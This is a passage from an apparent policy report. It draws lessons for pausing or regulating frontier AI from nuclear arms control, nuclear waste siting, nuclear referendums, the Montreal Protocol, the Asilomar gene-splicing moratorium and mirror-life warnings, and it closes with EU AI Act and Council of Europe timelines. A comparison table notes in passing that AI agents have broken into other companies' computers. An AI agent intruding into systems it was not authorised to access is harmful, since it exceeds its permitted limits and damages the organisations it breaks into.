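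The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on nuclear weapons while the UN discussed international control. The Americans had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the UN talks were suspended that November. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials supported international control only if they had to give up nothing. Both governments soon valued the talks mainly as propaganda. Transparency also conflicted with security, since any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like preparation for an attack.

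American overconfidence made a compromise less likely. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and one American war plan assumed that the nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. A government that expects to stay ahead for a decade has less reason to give up its lead for an agreement, and it has less to offer in negotiations once its rival catches up.

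Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer policymaking would have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content to be the junior power, or two sides with roughly equal forces. They also warn that 1946 is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome. They have less evidence about Soviet intentions than about American ones, because historians have had less material to study. Still, Stalin's bomb programme is strong evidence that he would have refused any plan the Americans could accept.

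### What governments agreed on later

In 1957 governments founded the UN's nuclear organisation, the IAEA, with a much smaller job than the authority proposed in 1946. It helps countries use nuclear energy and inspects them to check that they are not diverting material to weapons, but it owns no mines and runs no power stations. When it finds a violation, it can only report to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

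The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons in return for promising to negotiate disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons, accept IAEA inspections and receive help with peaceful uses.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch's proposal, June 1946 | UN commission's vote, December 1946 | 6 months |
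| Same | First Soviet test, August 1949 | 3 years |
| Same | IAEA founded, July 1957 | 11 years |
| Same | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, March 1970 | Almost 24 years |

The treaty came too late to prevent an arms race between the superpowers, which together had about 38,000 warheads when it took effect. But it probably helped prevent a wider one. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb within about a decade. Nine have it today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test.

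Inspection has sometimes failed inside the treaty too. Iran hid a nuclear programme while it was a member, until an opposition group, not the IAEA, revealed it in 2002. Years of sanctions followed before a deal in 2015, which the United States left in 2018.

### What AI researchers take from this history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Several treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. No comparable understanding yet exists for AI. Ord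 looks instead at Soviet spying on the American bomb project. He argues that if secrets leaked even from Los Alamos, an AI developer cannot count on a lead long enough to leave its safety work until the end.

Other authors have looked for AI's equivalent of uranium. Advanced chips are the most popular candidate, since they are physical objects and only a few companies can make them. Baker argues that if governments concentrate on chips and prepare verification methods in advance, checking an AI treaty could be no harder than checks they have handled before. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Chips give off no radiation for a detector to find. People can also copy a published model without repeating the training, whereas each new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium.

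The politics also differ, since governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, while private companies lead in AI. The bombing of Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons could do, but there is no equally clear demonstration of what AI might do. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country has enough to strike back after an attack. The superpowers therefore had a level at which they could stop, but nobody has identified one for AI.

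Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies are very different, for example by showing what will not work. This is only partly convincing, because a past failure has to resemble the AI case as much as a past success does before we can learn from it. The Baruch Plan is a good warning about AI if it failed because rivals distrust whoever is ahead, but a weaker one if it failed because Stalin was determined to have the bomb. The plan failed for several reasons, so anyone applying its lesson to AI first has to decide which of those reasons are present there.

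### Waste that waits above ground

Countries have also waited for agreement on nuclear waste, where delay is much less dangerous. Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, but plant owners can keep it for decades in pools and then in steel and concrete casks. Most specialists favour burying it deep in stable rock, and the difficulty is finding a community that will accept a burial site.

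The US Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which Congress passed in December 1982, committed the federal government to start taking spent fuel from power companies by 31 January 1998. In return, the companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. The Department of Energy was to compare sites across the country and choose two for repositories, one of them expected to be in the East. The search provoked protests almost everywhere. In 1987 Congress ended the comparison and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada.

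Nevada had no nuclear power stations, and many residents remembered the government's assurances about its bomb tests in the state. The 1982 law let a state veto a repository but let Congress override the veto. Nevada's governor used his veto in 2002, and Congress overrode it within months. The department applied for a licence in 2008. By 2010 Harry Reid of Nevada, an ally of President Obama, led the Senate. Obama's administration tried to withdraw the application that year, and Congress stopped funding the project.

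A court later ordered the NRC to use its leftover money to continue the review. In 2014 and 2015 the NRC's staff reported that the design met most of the safety requirements, but that the department lacked the land and water rights it needed. The hearings, in which Nevada and others had raised about 300 objections, did not resume. The project has cost roughly $15 billion, and the mountain contains an exploratory tunnel but no waste. Congress has never repealed its choice of site, so the department cannot pick another on its own.

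Power companies sued the government for failing to collect the fuel. By 2024 the government had paid them more than $10 billion in damages and expected to owe tens of billions more. About 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel remain at more than 70 sites. Congress had foreseen the need for temporary storage, but some members feared that a temporary store would become permanent. The 1987 law therefore barred the department from building one until a repository had a licence. This was supposed to keep up the pressure for a permanent repository, but when the repository stalled, the department could not build the temporary store either.

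### How Finland got a site

In 1983 Finland's government set a timetable for disposing of nuclear waste. The power companies were to screen the country for sites, choose one by the end of 2000 and begin disposal around 2020. They investigated five places and then studied four in more detail. A 1987 law gave the municipality concerned a veto that neither the government nor parliament could override.

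Eurajoki, on the west coast, already had two reactors on the island of Olkiluoto. Its council had once opposed burying waste there but dropped that policy in the 1990s. In January 2000 it voted 20 to 7 in favour. The government approved the project in principle that December, on schedule, and parliament confirmed the decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

Posiva, owned by the power companies, started digging the tunnels, called Onkalo, in 2004. They are more than 400 metres deep. Posiva received a construction licence in 2015, applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021, and began a trial run without spent fuel in August 2024. The nuclear safety regulator was due to finish reviewing the application in 2023, but the ministry extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and then to the end of 2025. Disposal has missed its original starting date by at least five years. Even so, Finland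 had an approved site 17 years after setting its timetable, while the United States still has no licensed site for spent fuel more than forty years after passing its law.

| | United States | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to build the repository | The federal government | The companies that produced the waste |
| Sites studied in depth before the choice | One, after 1987 | Four |
| Local refusal | Congress could override the state | Final |
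| Host's experience of nuclear power | None; bomb tests | Two reactors |
| Order of decisions | Site imposed, then safety review | Consent in principle, then detailed safety review |

The veto gave Posiva a reason to persuade Eurajoki. The municipality gained tax revenue and jobs, and Posiva agreed to lease and restore a local manor house, a deal that helped pay for a new home for the elderly. Critics can reasonably call this buying consent, but the council could have refused the waste and still kept the reactors and their tax revenue. Nevada's officials had much less to gain by bargaining, since Congress could overrule them.

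Finland is a small country with unusually high trust in its authorities, so its procedure might not work as well elsewhere. An American case suggests that local consent matters outside Finland too. Leaders in Carlsbad, New Mexico, invited the federal government to bury waste from weapons production nearby. After a long dispute with the state, a repository opened there in 1999.

Finland and Sweden let public authorities decide when the evidence on nuclear waste disposal was good enough. Finland did not wait for every scientist to agree on its method, which encloses spent fuel in copper canisters. Some Swedish researchers argue that copper could corrode faster than expected. In 2018 a Swedish court found the evidence on the canisters insufficient for a similar project, but Sweden's government approved the project in 2022 after further study.

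### Conditions that somebody had a reason to meet

Finland's disposal method came from a Swedish law, the Stipulation Act of 1977, which barred power companies from loading fuel into a new reactor until they had shown how they could dispose of its waste with complete safety. The companies had expensive reactors waiting, so they started a joint research programme and published a first design within a year. Their improved design of 1983 became the basis for both the Swedish and the Finnish repositories. "Complete safety" was an impossible standard if taken literally, and politicians quarrelled over it so badly that a government fell in 1978. The next government accepted a less literal reading.

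California had passed a similar law in 1976, forbidding new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of the waste. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Fifty years after the law passed, its condition remains unmet, because only federal officials could approve a disposal method and, unlike the power companies that wanted plants, they lost nothing by failing to do so.

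Someone drafting a condition for resuming AI development could learn from this difference. If developers can meet the condition by producing evidence, they have a strong reason to pay for the research. They also have a reason to overstate the evidence, so an independent body has to judge it. If the condition depends on people who gain nothing from meeting it, it may work as a permanent ban even if nobody intended one.

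### Three public decisions about nuclear power

Austria held a referendum on nuclear power only after it had built a plant. By 1978 the plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was ready to start. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported it, called the referendum to settle a growing dispute and hinted that he might resign if he lost. On 5 November, 50.5% voted against the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Some conservatives who favoured nuclear power may have voted no to get rid of Kreisky, but he stayed in office. Parliament then banned nuclear power unless another referendum allowed it.

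The owners kept the plant ready until 1985 in case politicians changed their minds. By then it had cost about 14 billion schillings, or roughly €1 billion, without ever producing electricity. Running at 80% of its capacity, it could have generated about 4.8 terawatt-hours a year, part of which coal plants supplied instead. Generating all of it from coal would cause about 120 deaths a year, at the average death rate given earlier. The real number was probably much lower, because Austria also used hydropower and imports, and fitted its newer coal plants with good filters.

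Denmark held its debate before building any nuclear power plants. Power companies wanted reactors in the early 1970s, but campaigners asked for time to discuss them, and in 1976 the government postponed the decision, partly because of the waste. In March 1985 parliament voted to leave nuclear power out of the country's energy plans. Denmark had no finished plant to write off, but coal supplied about nine-tenths of its electricity around 1990. Wind has since replaced most of that coal. The decision had lasted forty years when the government announced a study of new reactor types in 2025.

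Sweden voted in March 1980 with six reactors running and six more finished or under construction. All three options on the ballot involved an eventual phase-out. The two that allowed all twelve reactors to operate won 58% of the vote together, while 39% voted to close the six running reactors within ten years. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for the phase-out. By the late 1980s the twelve reactors produced nearly half of Sweden's electricity, and parliament dropped the deadline in 1997. The government forced only two reactors to close, both at Barsebäck, and compensated their owner. In 2010, the original deadline, parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones.

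| Country | State of construction at the decision | Main cost | Did the decision last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | One plant finished, never started | The plant, and some extra coal | Yes |
| Denmark, 1985 | Nothing built | Decades of heavy coal use | Yes, for forty years at least |
| Sweden, 1980 | Twelve reactors running or on the way | Two reactors closed early | No |

These cases fit Collingridge's view that dependence makes a technology hard to control. In Austria one company lost its investment, but no factory or household relied on the plant. Sweden would have had to replace half its electricity to phase out nuclear power. Austria's decision also shows that a tiny majority can produce a lasting result if the losers need a new vote to undo it. But three countries are too few to separate the effect of dependence from other causes. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 strengthened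 opposition in all three, and Austria had far more hydropower than Denmark.

### What continues while people disagree

Sweden's government had full legal power to close its reactors, so the power to enforce a decision is not enough to make it last. Much depended on what happened by default when politicians failed to agree. In Austria, the plant stayed idle after 1978, and Denmark remained without reactors. In Sweden, the reactors kept running, so each postponement favoured the side that had lost the argument about the long term.

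The default also explains why the American deadlock over waste has lasted so long. Fuel can stay in casks for another year at moderate cost, and no single year is bad enough to force a decision. The waiting can therefore continue, even though it may be wasteful.

Without an agreement in 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union would both keep developing nuclear weapons, and no authority could stop either of them. Even Baruch's plan allowed the Americans to continue until the control system worked, as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* complained. Only force could have made the Soviet Union wait. Several American generals favoured it, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, argued that the United States should threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the public was tired of war, the Americans had few bombs and did not know where the Soviet plants were, and an attack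 would probably have led the Soviet Union to invade western Europe.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a better default for most of its members, since they had no bombs and only had to continue without them. The superpowers could also pressure their allies by offering protection to those that complied. This pressure was weaker than a government's authority over its own power companies, and it did not stop India from testing a nuclear device in 1974.

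Denmark had a milder version of the same problem. Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, and both its reactors were running by 1977. Denmark could keep reactors off its own soil, but it had no power to close these two. Danish governments complained for years before Sweden shut the first in 1999 and the second in 2005. A country that paused AI development on its own would be in a similar position, except that a foreign AI system could harm it from much farther away. An international pause would start from the same default as in 1946. Developers in several countries would already be building, and they could continue until a treaty required them to stop and gave someone the power to enforce it.

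## Two faster cases: ozone-depleting chemicals and gene splicing

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first limited and later almost ended the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies in several countries were selling for use in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Molecular biologists acted even faster. In 1974 they suspended some of their own gene-splicing experiments, and within two years the US government had issued safety rules for the work.

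| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about CFCs, June 1974 | US ban on most CFC spray cans, 1978 | 4 years |
| Same | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years |
| Vienna Convention on ozone, March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2½ years |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Decision to end CFC production, June 1990 | Almost 3 years |
| Gene-splicing moratorium, July 1974 | US guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months |
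| US guidelines, June 1976 | First major relaxation, December 1978 | 2½ years |

Thirteen years is fast only compared with the climate talks, which took twice as long to get from a warning to a treaty that set no binding emissions cuts.

### Acting on a prediction

The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published their warning about CFCs in *Nature* in 1974. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. The warning was a prediction, since nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

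The United States acted on the theory anyway. A National Academy of Sciences panel supported it in 1976, and two years later the government banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. This was relatively easy because other propellants were cheap and many customers had already stopped buying the cans. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. World CFC consumption fell for a while, but growth in other uses had made up the difference by the mid-1980s. Meanwhile, the science seemed to become less alarming. The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose from about 7% in 1976 to more than 16% in 1979, then fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984.

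Governments met in Vienna in March 1985 with two competing proposals. The United States and its allies wanted everyone to ban CFC spray cans, as they already had. The European Community preferred a ceiling on production capacity, which its factories were not yet using in full. Each side was asking for the measure that would cost it least. They could not agree, so the Vienna Convention contains no limits on CFCs. Its members promised to cooperate on research and share data, and they could add binding protocols later. The delegates also asked the UN Environment Programme to restart talks on a protocol, with 1987 as the target.

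Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Farman's team suspected CFCs, but other scientists suggested that air currents or the solar cycle might explain it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 without waiting for the cause to be established. Two weeks later, scientists announced strong evidence from research flights over Antarctica that chlorine was responsible.

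### A weak treaty that members could strengthen

Under the Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. They also had to freeze their consumption of three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries could wait ten years longer. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so governments could calculate it from factory and customs records. The Protocol weighted each chemical by its power to destroy ozone. For example, a country that used 100 tonnes of CFC-12, with a weight of 1, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, with a weight of 0.8, had a total of 100 + 40 = 140. It had to reduce that total to 70 but could choose how to divide the cut between the two.

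Halving consumption was not enough, because CFCs last for decades and chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising even if every country had complied. But the negotiators had allowed for being wrong. Panels of experts had to reassess the science and the available technology at least every four years, and members could then tighten the limits on any chemical the Protocol already covered. If members could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided it accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. The new limits bound every member, including those that had voted against them, without another round of ratification, which was required only for adding new chemicals.

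Members have never needed a vote to tighten the limits, but a country that objects knows it could be outvoted. That gives it a reason to compromise, which oil exporters at a climate conference do not have. In London in June 1990, members decided to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. If a government had insisted on an adequate treaty in 1987, there would probably have been no treaty that year, and so no procedure to produce an adequate one five years later.

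The process still works, though not on every subject. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty's members, reports that they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to help developing countries comply, a little over half of it new money. They could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Both matter because in 2018 scientists discovered that somebody was still releasing large amounts of a banned CFC, and later traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery, but they might have gone unnoticed in a region without monitoring stations.

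### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if policies stayed the same, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Hundreds of experts contributed to the next assessment. The full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

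Some recent estimates put the recovery later. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research that found recovery could take up to a decade longer because of space debris and feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products. The Protocol largely exempts feedstocks on the assumption that hardly any would escape.

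The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) notes that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. The Pulse of NH attributes the change to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates Antarctic air. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole, at 10.5 million square miles, would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

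So even the Montreal Protocol, the great success among environmental treaties, will have taken about eighty years to undo the damage, because CFCs already in the air disappear slowly. CFC emissions in the thirteen years before the Protocol did harm, but people could survive it.

### What made the ozone agreement possible

The usual explanation begins with the small number of producers. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few other chemical companies made most of the rest, so production was easy to count. The companies nevertheless lobbied effectively against controls until 1986, when DuPont came out in favour of international limits. An environmental group had sued the government to get a stricter national law, so American producers had good reason to fear one, and they preferred a treaty that would also bind their European rivals.

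The availability of substitutes explains the spray-can bans well, but explains the Protocol less well than people often assume. In 1987, no company was selling good replacements on a large scale for the chemicals used in refrigeration and electronics. DuPont had cut back its research around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could supply alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them, which the Protocol then did. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of these negotiations, Parson stresses how much the later progress owed to the expert panels that brought industry's engineers together to look for alternatives. Some of the replacements turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

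A visible, measurable harm clearly helped. The ozone hole gave the public a picture of the danger, and skin cancer gave people in rich countries a personal reason to care. The United States also had no reason to free-ride. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an American government estimate that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, even if no other country joined. Such estimates depend heavily on the value they give to lives saved many decades later, but the margin was enormous.

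The Protocol also threatened outsiders with a loss of trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and later to stop exporting to them. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), considers this threat central to the treaty's success. In the earlier hundred-country example, a country gained 4 by joining a general agreement and 4.95 by staying out, so any trade loss greater than 0.95 would make joining the better choice. Members rarely had to carry out the threat, since almost everyone joined. But the threat alone was not enough for China and India, which stayed out until members set up a fund in 1990 to pay for developing countries' extra costs.

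In a comment on an online forum, AI governance researcher Josephine Schwab offers three lessons for AI safety, two of which draw on the Protocol. She argues that it succeeded because scientists gave policymakers specific quantities to act on, and she would make capability thresholds a legal condition for deploying AI. She also wants countries that leave an AI treaty to lose market access or face some other penalty. She admits that thresholds are hard to set for systems that change so quickly. The trade penalty looks more promising, provided members control something outsiders need, such as advanced chips. But the penalty would have to outweigh the advantage of having the most capable AI, and a government might value that advantage far more than a supply of refrigerants.

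### The moratorium on gene splicing

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that they could join DNA from different sources and copy it inside bacteria. Other biologists quickly saw the dangers. Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. At the request of colleagues, the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks.

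Eleven people signed the committee's letter of July 1974, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, a discoverer of DNA's structure. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses. All other gene splicing could continue, though the committee urged caution with animal DNA. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to draw up guidelines, and proposed an international conference early the next year. So the moratorium was narrow, and scientists knew roughly when they would revisit it.

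About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They replaced the moratorium with a scale that set stricter containment for experiments suspected of being more dangerous, though they wanted a few experiments to remain off limits. Containment was partly physical, ranging from ordinary benches to sealed rooms, and partly biological, since researchers could use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The participants did not need consensus, and on the last day the great majority approved the statement over a few objections.

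The NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Researchers then learned more, partly by doing the experiments the guidelines allowed. In 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ by accident. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in December 1978 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed no special approval.

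With gene splicing, deliberation came first and ended. It held for the reasons Parson gives for the better management of research risks. Few laboratories could do the work, and the people in them knew one another. Most American laboratories depended on NIH grants, which the agency could withdraw without a new law. When Martin Cline of the University of California tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval, he lost several of his grants. Scientists also had a strong motive to finish deliberating, because they wanted to get back to their experiments.

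Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the kind of gene-splicing experiments the committee feared, though this alone does not show whether the precautions were necessary. Watson soon regretted the moratorium as a waste of effort. He may have been right, but the scientists of 1974 could not have known that, and their caution did little harm because delaying some experiments by a couple of years did not stop the field from growing.

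### What Asilomar left out

Critics object most often to who was invited. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. The organisers admitted journalists, but nobody there represented laboratory workers or people who lived near the laboratories. The NIH, which wrote the rules, was also the main funder of the research, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote the reactors it regulated.

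Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed in 1976 that laypeople could deliberate quickly on the same question. When Harvard planned a new laboratory for riskier experiments, the city council suspended that work and appointed a board made up mostly of residents with no expertise in the subject. The board heard scientists on both sides and recommended allowing the research under somewhat stricter conditions than the NIH's. The council made the recommendations law in February 1977, seven months after the suspension began. Involving more people need not delay a decision by decades, at least when they have a specific proposal to consider and the power to decide on it.

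The organisers of Asilomar deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety. This made agreement easier but left out what may have been the greater danger, since the Soviet Union was then expanding its secret biological weapons programme and wanted to use the new methods. Soviet scientists attended, but no containment guideline could have controlled work in a Soviet military laboratory.

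Commerce also got little attention. In November 1974, four months into the moratorium, Stanford filed for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared. The guidelines bound only institutions that received federal money, and companies complied voluntarily. Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none. By then drug companies were racing to make human insulin in bacteria, so a conference held a few years later would have had to deal with shareholders' interests as well as professors'. Berg later doubted that his approach would work as well in a science where many researchers had commercial interests.

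### A warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to decide what to do about mirror bacteria, which they fear, before anyone can build one. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Because immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria might be unable to infect it.

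On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, called for a halt to work towards mirror organisms, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»*. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had once hoped to make such organisms but changed their minds while writing the 299-page technical report behind the warning. They thought the ability to build one was at least a decade away and would take heavy investment. The danger remains uncertain. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers think the reversed structure could hide a bacterium from the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells.

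The scientists have won much agreement in principle. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with that verdict. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium in 2025. KZ24 reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued their own warning in 2026, and that in July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from creating mirror life. Specialists met again in Singapore in September.

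Progress toward binding rules has been slower. Almost two years after the warning, advocates were still asking governments to refuse funding for mirror organisms and to screen orders for unusual biochemical components. Berg and his colleagues had federal guidelines in the same amount of time. They were asking one agency to regulate work that its own grantees wanted to resume, whereas opponents of mirror life need many countries to act against a danger that is still distant. They also have no laboratories pressing for a decision.

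They also have to decide where research should stop. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, and few people want to ban them. But a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds a cell's proteins, could help make these drugs and would also be a step towards a mirror cell. If chemists can make the useful molecules without a living mirror organism, society loses little by not creating one. AI developers would have to give up more, because the general capability that worries people is also the product they want to sell.

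### The conditions compared

No single condition explains both successes. Gene splicers agreed to limits though no harm was visible, and the Montreal Protocol succeeded even though companies had money at stake. But in both cases someone could punish rule-breakers, and the people who had to stop could still do something similar and nearly as valuable. These are the two conditions that frontier AI is furthest from meeting.

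| Condition | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Gene splicing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Favourable: a few chemical companies made most CFCs, although millions of people used them | Favourable: few laboratories had the skills, and their leaders knew one another | Mixed: few companies can train frontier models, but they are in rival countries, and anyone can copy published weights |
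| Substitutes | Favourable: spray cans had cheap ones by the 1970s, and regulation gave companies a reason to develop the rest | Favourable: researchers could use weakened bacteria or turn to safer experiments | Mostly unfavourable: existing and specialised models can do much useful work, but they do not offer a lead over rivals |
| Visible harm | Favourable from 1985: scientists could measure the ozone hole every year | Unfavourable: the danger was hypothetical, though caution was cheap enough that this mattered little | Mixed: agents have broken into other companies' computers, but the gravest dangers are still forecasts |
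| Enforcement | Favourable: members restricted trade with outsiders and paid poorer countries to comply | Favourable in universities, where the NIH could withdraw grants; weak for companies and military laboratories | Unfavourable across borders: no treaty limits training, though control over advanced chips could give one some force |
| Commercial stakes | Moderate: CFCs were a small part of DuPont's sales, and it could sell the replacements | Low in 1974, when hardly any company used the method; rising by 1976 | Very high: leading companies have staked their future on selling more capable models |

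## How long AI agreements have taken, and what past durations can predict

No treaty limits the training of frontier models, but governments have finished several other AI laws and agreements. In this short record, as in the climate record, governments completed the texts within a few years, but the demanding duties are taking much longer.

| Measure | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
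| Same | Same | Duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Same | Same | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Same | Same | Duties for high-risk AI inside products, August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| Law postponing the high-risk duties | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |
| Council of Europe convention | Order to draft it, June 2022 | Open for signature, September 2024 | 2 years 2 months |
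| Same | Same | In force | Not by October 2026, after more than 4 years |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Promise, September 2024 | General Assembly sets them up, August 2025 | 11 months |

### What governments have agreed on so far

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious of these measures. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, member governments settled their position in December 2022, and a year later they reached a deal with the European Parliament after three days of talks. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but companies did not yet have to comply with most of it.

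The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* spreads the Act's duties over four years. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models applied from that August, though nobody could enforce those duties until August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, come last, although they were the core of the 2021 proposal. Companies were due to follow them from 2 August 2026, but now have until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

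The EU postponed these duties much faster than it had written them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the duties would have started. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press text from the EU's diplomatic service, presents the change as a matter of legal certainty and competitiveness. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. The law that postponed the duties also bans AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes of real people or child sexual abuse material. Few companies had any reason to resist this addition. Negotiators agreed on it in May 2026, and it applies from December, seven months later.

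The postponement did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI. Lawmakers added these duties during the negotiations, so counting from April 2021 overstates how long they took. They began to apply less than three years after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written the first binding treaty on AI. It began studying whether the treaty was feasible in 2019. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* dates the order to draft it to 30 June 2022. Ministers adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, including the United States,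 Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it by then. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. It will then take at least another three months.

The drafters finished in under two years partly because they left each government to decide the difficult question of how to cover private companies. A member may apply the treaty's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, Ukraine prefers other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act. Private companies train most frontier models, so a government's choice largely determines whether the treaty changes anything for those models.

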